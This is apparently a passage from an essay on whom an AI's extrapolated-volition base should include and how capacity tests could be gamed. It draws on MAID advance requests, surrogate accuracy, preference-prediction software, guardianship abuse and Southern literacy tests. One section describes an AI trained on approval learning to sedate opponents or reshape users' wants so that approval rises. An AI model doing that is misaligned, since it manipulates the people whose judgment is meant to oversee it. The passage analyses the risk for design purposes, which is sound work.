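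Quebec has accepted advance requests for medical assistance in dying since 30 October 2024. According to CityNews' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026), people had registered 3,463 requests by 4 October 2026, but the province did not yet have a figure for how many had led to a death. Canada's Criminal Code still forbade the practice. Quebec's prosecutors issued guidance to reassure doctors, but some remained reluctant because they feared prosecution, according to AQDMD's *Annonce d’Ottawa sur l’aide médicale à mourir* (2026), a statement by a group that campaigns for assisted dying.

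On 27 October 2026, the federal government introduced a bill to remove the ban on advance requests. As Infobae's *Crecen las críticas por un proyecto de ley en el Parlamento* (2026) explains, a patient who had made such a request would also have to be in an advanced state of irreversible decline when the time came, with persistent and intolerable suffering that nobody could reasonably relieve. Each province would decide whether to allow advance requests, and Alberta has already passed a law against them.

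Supporters of the change argue that without it people give up good months. The campaign group Dying with Dignity told CityNews that some Canadians with dementia have chosen to die early, while they could still consent, because they feared being trapped later. Krista Carr of Inclusion Canada, a disability organisation, objects that consent is the most basic protection a person has against being killed. The geriatrician Samir Sinha is comfortable with acting on the earlier request when a patient is clearly suffering in the way she predicted. The hardest cases for Sinha are patients who no longer recognise their children, as they had feared, but seem happy.

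The Dutch rule and the Canadian bill both require an earlier request and present suffering, so neither would let a doctor end Margo's life while she is content. In effect, her earlier self and her present self can each block the act. Laws on refusing treatment tend to give the earlier self more power. England's Mental Capacity Act lets people refuse treatment in advance, and the refusal binds doctors unless, among other exceptions, the person has since done something clearly inconsistent with it.

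A double veto suits irreversible acts, and an AI could adopt one for anything it might do to Margo herself. It doesn't help the AI decide what Margo wants for the rest of the world, because a veto by a self with no view would block everything.

### How well relatives predict

Many patients leave no document, or one that doesn't cover the situation, so a relative or chosen representative has to say what the patient would have wanted. Researchers test how accurate these surrogates are by giving them and the patient the same hypothetical scenarios while the patient can still answer. David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), covering 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed the subject with them.

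Average accuracy is similar in studies that include dementia or brain damage among their scenarios. The percentages that Clayton and colleagues collected have a median of 71% but range from 33% to 100%. Both extremes come from one experiment with only fourteen pairs, in which every relative who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who heard only a description. A larger study of 60 pairs found an average accuracy of 39%. Two studies from the 1990s linked earlier conversations with better predictions, but one from 2009 found no benefit.

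*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* calls relatives no more reliable than chance. Their pooled accuracy of 68% is better than a coin toss, but that may be the wrong comparison. If 70% of patients would refuse resuscitation in some scenario, a relative who always answered "refuse" would be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the patient.

A representative's testimony is therefore weak evidence for an AI. With the invented formula 2p − 1, 68% accuracy on a yes-or-no question gives an influence of 0.36. These questions were about medical treatment, which many families have at least thought about. Walter's daughter would probably be less accurate if the AI asked what her father wanted for people in the next century.

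### Software that predicts a patient's wishes

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed replacing some of this guesswork with statistics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that treatment preferences correlate with factors such as age, gender, education and religion. A model built from a large survey could therefore estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose. Critics replied that guessing Walter's choice from his demographic group does not respect Walter.

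Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) answered with a more ambitious design in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. They would further train a language model on material by or about one person, such as emails, interviews and medical records, until it could predict that person's choices. This is the closest proposal in medicine to extrapolating a lost volition. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say they have not yet finished and tested a detailed prototype of their own.

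Two of their critics, Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, helped to build a simpler one. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the results, based on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. The team trained one model on demographic facts, another on the kind of data found in health records, and a third on richer information about each person's preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation after a cardiac arrest more accurately than the person's partner did, and the best model was right 70.6% of the time.

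The models did well, and it is slightly alarming that even the one given only demographic facts predicted more accurately than people's husbands and wives. But a model can be accurate overall without identifying what a particular patient wants. Suppose 300 of 1,000 similar patients would want resuscitation. A program that predicts the most likely answer for each patient would predict "no" for all 1,000, which is right for about 70% of them and wrong for everyone who would want resuscitation. An AI could instead record a 30% chance for each patient. That would give the right total for the group, but it still wouldn't show what Walter in particular would want.

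Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that training on personal material can't solve that problem, though it is meant to. If Walter once wrote an email about how he would want to die, his doctors should read the email, which has more context than any prediction based on it. If he wrote nothing relevant, the program's prediction will be based on what people in general want but worded to sound like him.

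The dilemma is persuasive about single, explicit statements but less so about patterns. A man's attitude to risk or pain may emerge from ten thousand messages, none of which mentions medicine, and no doctor has time to read them all. Earp and colleagues cite encouraging evidence from outside medicine. In one study, language models based on interviews predicted people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people themselves reproduced those answers two weeks later.

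Testing a predictor on the patients who need it is much harder. Margo can't tell researchers whether it predicted her preferences correctly, and Earp and colleagues note that even patients who recover may have changed in the meantime. Researchers can compare predictions with the answers of people who still have capacity or are about to lose it. Some commentators on the 2024 proposal suggested having the software draft an advance directive for the person to correct while they still can. An AI could similarly show newly diagnosed patients its extrapolation of their volition, let them correct it, and record what they accept.

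Even a perfect predictor of this kind would not settle the dispute about Margo. It predicts the wishes patients had when they were last autonomous, which are the wishes Dworkin would follow. Earp and colleagues add that a patient's current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right, but the software doesn't determine how much weight they should get.

### Voting for someone who never could

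Margo's representative can work from her past, but some people never had the abilities that a representative would need to reconstruct. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in 2009 that equal respect requires giving these people a vote, which a guardian would cast in their interests. She wrote that such citizens otherwise "do not count".

Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that the proposal to have someone vote on behalf of people who lack self-consciousness and practical reason is inconsistent and, more seriously, incoherent. If the purpose is to protect interests, animals have interests too, and wolves would benefit if someone voted against politicians who support shooting wolves from helicopters. If the purpose is to affirm human dignity, children have as much dignity, yet denying a twelve-year-old the vote does not seem to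 insult her.

Wasserman and McMahan call the proposal incoherent because a vote expresses a judgement, and a guardian who votes on behalf of someone incapable of judging expresses only the guardian's own. The right to vote also includes the right to vote foolishly, which a guardian can't responsibly exercise, because choosing a candidate who would harm the person would breach the guardian's duty. The two accept that a guardian may protect the person's interests by voting, but deny that this lets the person vote. They prefer the position of Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who openly treat a trustee's vote as a form of exclusion, which they justify by the protection it gives.

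The argument about incoherence is weaker for an AI than for an election, because the AI needs a volition from each person rather than a vote, and someone who couldn't judge a candidate can still want things. Saikewicz wanted not to be in pain, and an AI could count that want as his own without relying on a guardian.

But on questions about how other people should live, Wasserman and McMahan's point holds. A guardian with Saikewicz's share of influence would have no opinion of Saikewicz's to express, so the guardian's own opinions would count twice. If the purpose is to keep people like him safe, a designer could instead limit each person's share to the wants they show, or protect their welfare by a rule that doesn't depend on anyone's volition. The objection about animals applies to both solutions, since a wolf shows that it wants to avoid pain as clearly as Saikewicz did.

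## How each scheme can be gamed

A guardian who spoke for Saikewicz would control a second share of influence, which some people would want for their own purposes. Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* that a group could enlarge its share of the future by keeping other people out of the extrapolation base. Suppose 100 million adults want the same unusual thing. They have 1.25% of the influence in a base of 8 billion people. A minimum age of eighteen would exclude 2.4 billion children and raise the group's share to about 1.8%, and the group could argue for that rule without mentioning what it wants.

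If human volitions converge when an AI extrapolates them, excluding a rival gains nothing, because the rival would have wanted the same future. But nobody can check in advance whether they converge. Yudkowsky designed CEV partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the starting procedure. When someone advises him on whom an AI should obey, he deletes the adviser's own name from the advice before considering it. A capacity test lets people get around this precaution if they know their own scores. Someone who scores 0.85 can propose counting everyone above 0.8 without naming themselves.

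### Four things to manipulate

A manipulator can target the rule, the test, the person being tested or the timing. Someone who controls the rule can move the cut-off, or redefine capacity so that fluent talkers score higher. An assessor can give some people easier questions or more lenient marking. A manipulator can also raise a person's actual ability through teaching and good medical care, or lower it through isolation and sedatives. A nephew who dislikes Ruth's opinions can lower her score by booking her assessment for the evening.

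People can game a cutoff date even when there is no test. In 2004 the Australian government announced a payment of A$3,000 for each child born from 1 July onwards. The economists Joshua Gans and Andrew Leigh later estimated that parents had delayed more than 1,000 births to qualify. If an AI counted everyone alive on a date announced in advance, some families would try to bring births forward, and others would try to keep a dying relative alive until that date.

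### Fifty people or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people have capacity scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a faction can raise anyone's score by 0.05. With a cut-off at 0.5, the faction needs to reach only the 50 or so people who score between 0.45 and 0.5, and it gains a full vote from each. If each vote is instead weighted by the person's score, the faction gains only 0.05 of a vote per person, so it has to reach nearly all 1,000 people to gain about the same total.

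The table adds two other weight functions described earlier, the three broad steps and the line capped at 0.6.

| Scheme | People worth working on | Total votes gained | Average gain per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Three broad steps | 100 | 37.5 | 0.375 |
| Line capped at 0.6 | 600 | 48 | 0.08 |
| Straight line | Nearly 1,000 | 49 | 0.05 |
| Equal inclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

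The totals depend almost entirely on the gap between the highest and lowest weights. If N people have evenly spread scores and the faction raises each score by a small amount δ, then:

votes gained ≈ N × δ × (f(1) − f(0))

The shape of the weight function between the lowest and highest weights affects only how many people the faction has to reach. Sliding weights therefore make manipulation more laborious without much reducing the total number of votes it can gain. To reduce that total, a designer has to narrow the gap between the lowest and highest weights. If they were 0.8 and 1, the same effort would gain only 10 votes.

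The faction can also lower its opponents' scores, which is often easier because one sleepless night may be enough. If the scheme uses a cut-off, the faction would target the 50 opponents who score just above it.

New York's high-school exams show how people manipulate scores near a cut-off. Teachers used to mark their own schools' papers. Thomas Dee and colleagues estimated in 2019 that, between 2004 and 2010, teachers had raised about 40% of the scores that fell just below the pass marks. Many of them were probably being kind to students they knew. Such manipulation is at least easy to detect, because it leaves too few scores just below the line and too many just above it, whereas a faction that raised everyone's score by 0.05 would leave no such gap.

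The faction can target people near a cut-off only if it knows who they are. Keeping the scores secret would make those people harder to identify, but it would also prevent Walter's daughter from challenging his score.

### Literacy tests in the American South

White officials in the American South manipulated tests of voters' abilities for about seventy-five years, and they used all four methods. Starting in 1890, seven states adopted a requirement that voters be able to read and write. The Fifteenth Amendment forbade them to deny anyone the vote because of race, but literacy was a close substitute for race. According to the 1966 judgment in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach*, more than two-thirds of Black adults in each of these states were illiterate in 1890, compared with less than a quarter of white adults.

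The rule would also have disqualified many white people, so some states added a "grandfather clause". Oklahoma's clause exempted people who had been entitled to vote on 1 January 1866, and their descendants. Hardly any Black southerners could vote on that date. The Supreme Court struck the clause down in 1915.

Registrars had even more freedom in how they gave the test. They often excused white applicants or helped them with the answers, while Black applicants had to pass harder versions without help or a single mistake. Karst's *Literacy Test* quotes an Alabama registrar's reason for rejecting a Black applicant: "Error in spilling." The *Brief for the United States* in a case against Louisiana set out separate evidence on who had to take the test, who got help, which passages of the constitution registrars chose and how they graded the answers.

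Louisiana had 130,334 Black voters on its rolls in 1896, according to the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Political Participation* (1968). After the state adopted a new constitution, the number fell to 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904. Literacy tests were one cause of the drop. Southern states also used poll taxes, and white people often threatened or attacked Black voters.

In 1959 the U.S. Supreme Court still accepted literacy tests in principle, but its judgment (reproduced on FindLaw) conceded that a test "fair on its face" could perpetuate discrimination. *Gaston County v. United States* (1969) concerned a North Carolina county that had made all its voters register again in 1962. The Court accepted that the county had done this impartially. But the county had also run the schools, and between 1908 and 1929 it paid Black teachers between a fifth and a half of what it paid white teachers.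 In 1919, 98% of the white teachers qualified for a regular state certificate, compared with 5% of the Black teachers. The majority held that even impartial testing would perpetuate these inequities.

An AI might measure reflective capacity perfectly and still reward people who had made others less capable. If a government neglects one region's schools for thirty years, the region's low scores may be accurate, but the government should not gain influence from them.

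Suing officials county by county achieved little. In Dallas County, Alabama, four years of federal lawsuits raised the number of registered Black voters from 156 to 383, out of about 15,000 Black residents of voting age. When courts forbade one barrier to registration, some states switched to another. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 instead suspended literacy tests in places that had used them and where fewer than half of adults had registered or voted in 1964. In Mississippi, the share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 6.7% to 59.8% within about two years. Congress extended the suspension nationwide in 1970 and made it permanent in 1975.

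A well-trained AI could avoid the registrars' favouritism and mark everyone by the same standard. That would protect only the test, and people could still manipulate the rule, the date and the schools.

### Guardians, carers and parents

A guardian controls the affairs of someone a court considers incapable, so a dishonest guardian can profit from keeping that person officially incapable. By the 1920s, oil had made many Osage people in Oklahoma rich. Federal law put many of them under guardians until they could show they were competent, and the guardians were usually local white businessmen or lawyers. One government study estimated that guardians had stolen at least $8 million from the Osage before 1925.

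More recent guardians have also abused this power. April Parks, a professional guardian in Nevada, had about 400 wards over twelve years. In 2013 she arrived at the home of Rudy and Rennie North and took them to an assisted-living facility, after a court hearing they hadn't known about. In 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least sixteen years in prison for exploiting her wards. Courts and licensing bodies often check guardians poorly. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office applied to become a guardian in four states using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and qualified in all four.

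These guardians wanted money, and few would have gone to such trouble for a ward's vote. A share in setting the aims of a very powerful AI might be worth much more to them. If the AI excluded Walter, his share would be spread over billions of people, and whoever had him declared incapable would gain almost nothing. A guardian who spoke for him would gain the whole share. Letting a guardian speak for Walter is meant to protect him, but it would give a dishonest guardian a much stronger reason to have him declared incapable. Counting only the wants that Walter himself shows would remove most of that reason.

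A carer can also influence Walter without becoming his guardian. Lawyers call it undue influence when someone uses another person's trust or dependence to get a gift or a place in a will. English courts presume that certain people, such as doctors and solicitors, have influence over those who rely on them. If a patient gives a doctor a house, the doctor has to show that the patient decided freely.

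Extrapolation protects Walter well against lies. If a carer tells him that his daughter has abandoned him, the AI can correct the belief before working out what he wants. Extrapolation protects him less well against years of praise and disapproval that change what he cares about, because the resulting values may be sincere. An AI that relied on old letters and emails to reconstruct his earlier views would be easier to fool. A relative with his password could delete inconvenient emails, and a prediction based on the rest would look just as convincing.

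If parents cast proxy votes for their children, they gain influence by having more children. Suppose two groups each contain a million adults, and couples have two children in one group and four in the other. With their children's votes included, the groups have 2 million and 3 million votes. Counting the children's own volition also favours the group with larger families, but less reliably, since some children will grow up to disagree with their parents. Similarly, if care homes spoke for residents who had no relatives, a large care home company might control tens of thousands of votes.

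Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect that if people could copy themselves, constitutions would have to stop them from winning elections by paying for more "voting-clones", perhaps by giving each person and their copies a single vote to share.

### Builders who keep trying

The people who build the AI are in the best position to change the rule. Suppose they run the extrapolation, dislike the result and adjust the definition of capacity. They may think they are fixing a mistake, but if they keep adjusting the definition until they like the result, they have chosen the result themselves.

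Yudkowsky calls this gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to suit one party. He would allow the builders about three attempts, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future. Choosing among n options takes log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no choice takes 1 bit, a choice among three takes about 1.6, and a choice among sixteen takes 4. If the first attempt fails, he wants the builders to rethink their whole strategy before trying again, and he would call anyone who needed more than three attempts incompetent.

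The risk rises quickly with the number of attempts. If each definition has an independent 10% chance of favouring the builders' private hopes, the chance that at least one does is 27% after three attempts and 81% after sixteen. Arbital raises a problem that would affect even selfless builders. If a dozen definitions fail and the next one passes, it may have passed only because nobody can see its remaining flaws.

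Capacity schemes can be defined in unlimited ways, because the cut-off can go anywhere and the weight function can have any shape. Yudkowsky would let the AI try a few definitions, provided it looks only for a coherent answer and accepts the first adequate one. This is reasonable for questions such as how far to extrapolate. It would be dangerous to let the AI vary the base in the same way, because excluding people who disagree is the easiest way to get a coherent answer.

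Yudkowsky also dislikes giving more weight to wise and kind people. He says it "smacks of disenfranchisement", and that builders who wrote their own standards of wisdom and kindness into the procedure would be taking over the world by proxy. A test of reflective capacity is less openly partisan, because it measures an ability instead of a virtue, but the builders would still have to choose a definition, and they would know roughly whom each one favoured. For example, Walter would be excluded under Watson's standard but included under Jaworska's.

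If the builders never look at the result, they can't tailor it to their own wishes, but they also can't catch a disastrous error. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who inspect their extrapolated future and are horrified that nobody in it dies gloriously in battle. One solution is for a single volunteer to look and answer only "proceed" or "stop". Arbital suggests that the volunteer might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that the builders learn nothing else.

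The contributors' veto limits the builders' influence too. The extrapolated contributors can accept the result for everyone, accept the filtered version or reject both, but they can't edit either result. With three possible outcomes, they have at most 1.6 bits of influence, the same as Yudkowsky's three attempts. To stop people from using the veto as a bargaining tool, the AI would delete certain thoughts from the minds it models. People in the base could not adjust their wishes out of fear of a veto, and contributors could not reject the first result merely because they preferred the filtered one.

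Arbital describes the filter as a kind of poetic justice. If Alice would ignore everyone else once she had unchecked power, and the AI ignores that part of her, she can't easily complain that disregarding others is unfair.

People would still compete to count as contributors. Arbital would weight them by how much they contributed, but leaves open whether to measure what they achieved or what anyone could reasonably have expected them to achieve. An investor could exploit either measure by exaggerating how much the project depended on their money. The 1.6-bit limit also no longer applies if the contributors reject both versions and the builders start again with a new definition.

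### When the AI keeps the scores

An AI that measures people's capacity may also be teaching them, recommending their medicines or keeping them company. If its aims depend on the scores, anything it does to those people can change their scores and therefore its aims. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a related problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A program that selects articles and videos to maximize clicks can get more of them by changing its users, since people with more extreme tastes are easier to predict.

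Suppose developers train an AI to make plans that people in the base approve of, and 600 out of 1,000 people approve of its current plan. If 50 of the 400 opponents then fall below the cut-off, approval rises from 60% to about 63% (600 out of 950), although nobody has changed their mind. The AI doesn't have to intend this. If a sedative calms agitated patients and also lowers their capacity, training could reinforce recommending it because approval rises when opponents who take it are no longer counted, and the patients' doctors might notice only that the wards were quieter.

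Having one AI score people and another act would not solve the problem, because the acting AI would still affect the people being scored. Equal inclusion would remove the incentive to change anyone's capacity. But under every scheme, an AI trained on approval could still learn to change what people want.

### What each defence costs

Equal inclusion leaves nobody with a test to rig or a score to change, and Arbital's simple boundary of everyone alive is hard to redraw without people noticing. Its main cost is that it also gives a share to people who might use it to threaten everyone else. Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with an example. Suppose the extrapolated people bargain over the AI's aims, and if they fail to agree, the AI obeys one of them at random. Suppose also that 1% of them really want to create a hell for everyone else, that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good,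 and that anyone in the other 99% would choose the good future. The value of failing to agree is then:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would do better to give the 1% almost everything in return for being left alone. Yudkowsky accepts this as reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback. A capacity test would be a poor remedy, since cruel people may reflect very well.

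Another defence is to fix the base on a past date, so that nobody can prepare for it. The Voting Rights Act, passed in August 1965, covered states based on the tests they had in force on 1 November 1964, so a state could not escape by repealing its test. But Oklahoma's grandfather clause also used a past date, chosen because of whom it would exclude. A past date also leaves out children born since, about 130 million a year. The designer could draw the date by lot from the previous twelve months, which would make it hard for anyone to prepare or to pick a convenient date, and then add the babies born since.

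Capped weights stop a few people from gaining enormous influence by raising their scores with drugs or implants. They do little for people with the lowest scores, and as the table shows, a faction can gain nearly as many votes under a capped line as under an uncapped one. A minimum weight protects people like Walter better, but a minimum high enough to discourage manipulation, such as 0.8, prevents the weights from doing most of what they were meant to do.

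A designer who insists on a capacity test could put the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude someone. Gaston County had to prove that its literacy test had not discriminated. In reply to the government's case, it offered only a Black school principal's testimony that the county's schools could have taught any Black child to read well enough to pass, and the trial court found this unpersuasive. An AI's designer could likewise keep Walter in the base unless someone proved that he no longer valued anything and that neglect or sedation was not the cause. Some people without a volition of their own would stay in, but each would barely dilute anyone else's share.

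Independent assessors have a good record. After 1965, federal examiners went to 58 southern counties and by the end of 1967 had listed about 158,000 people as eligible to vote, roughly 151,000 of them nonwhite. The Department of Justice estimated that local registrars had added another 416,000 Black voters by May 1967, perhaps partly to keep the examiners away. In New York, the inflated scores disappeared after the state stopped schools from re-marking papers near the pass mark and from grading their own students.

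Even honest assessors can disagree about capacity, as clinicians often do, but finding independent assessors is the greater difficulty. Congress could send outsiders to Alabama, but every human assessor would have a stake in what a very powerful AI did, and so would the builders of an AI assessor. A panel from rival groups, in which any member could block an exclusion, would be harder to capture. But it would exclude very few people, so an elaborate test would hardly change the base.

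Any of these defences can also weaken over time. In 2013 the Supreme Court ended the system that required some states to get federal approval for new voting rules. In April 2026 it ruled six to three against a Louisiana map with a second majority-Black district. According to NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026), the ruling left Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act in place but took away nearly all of the Act's force. Section 2 requires judges to decide whether a voting rule discriminates, so its force depends on how they interpret it. The ban on literacy tests, which is still in force, needs much less interpretation because judges only have to determine whether a state gives voters a test.
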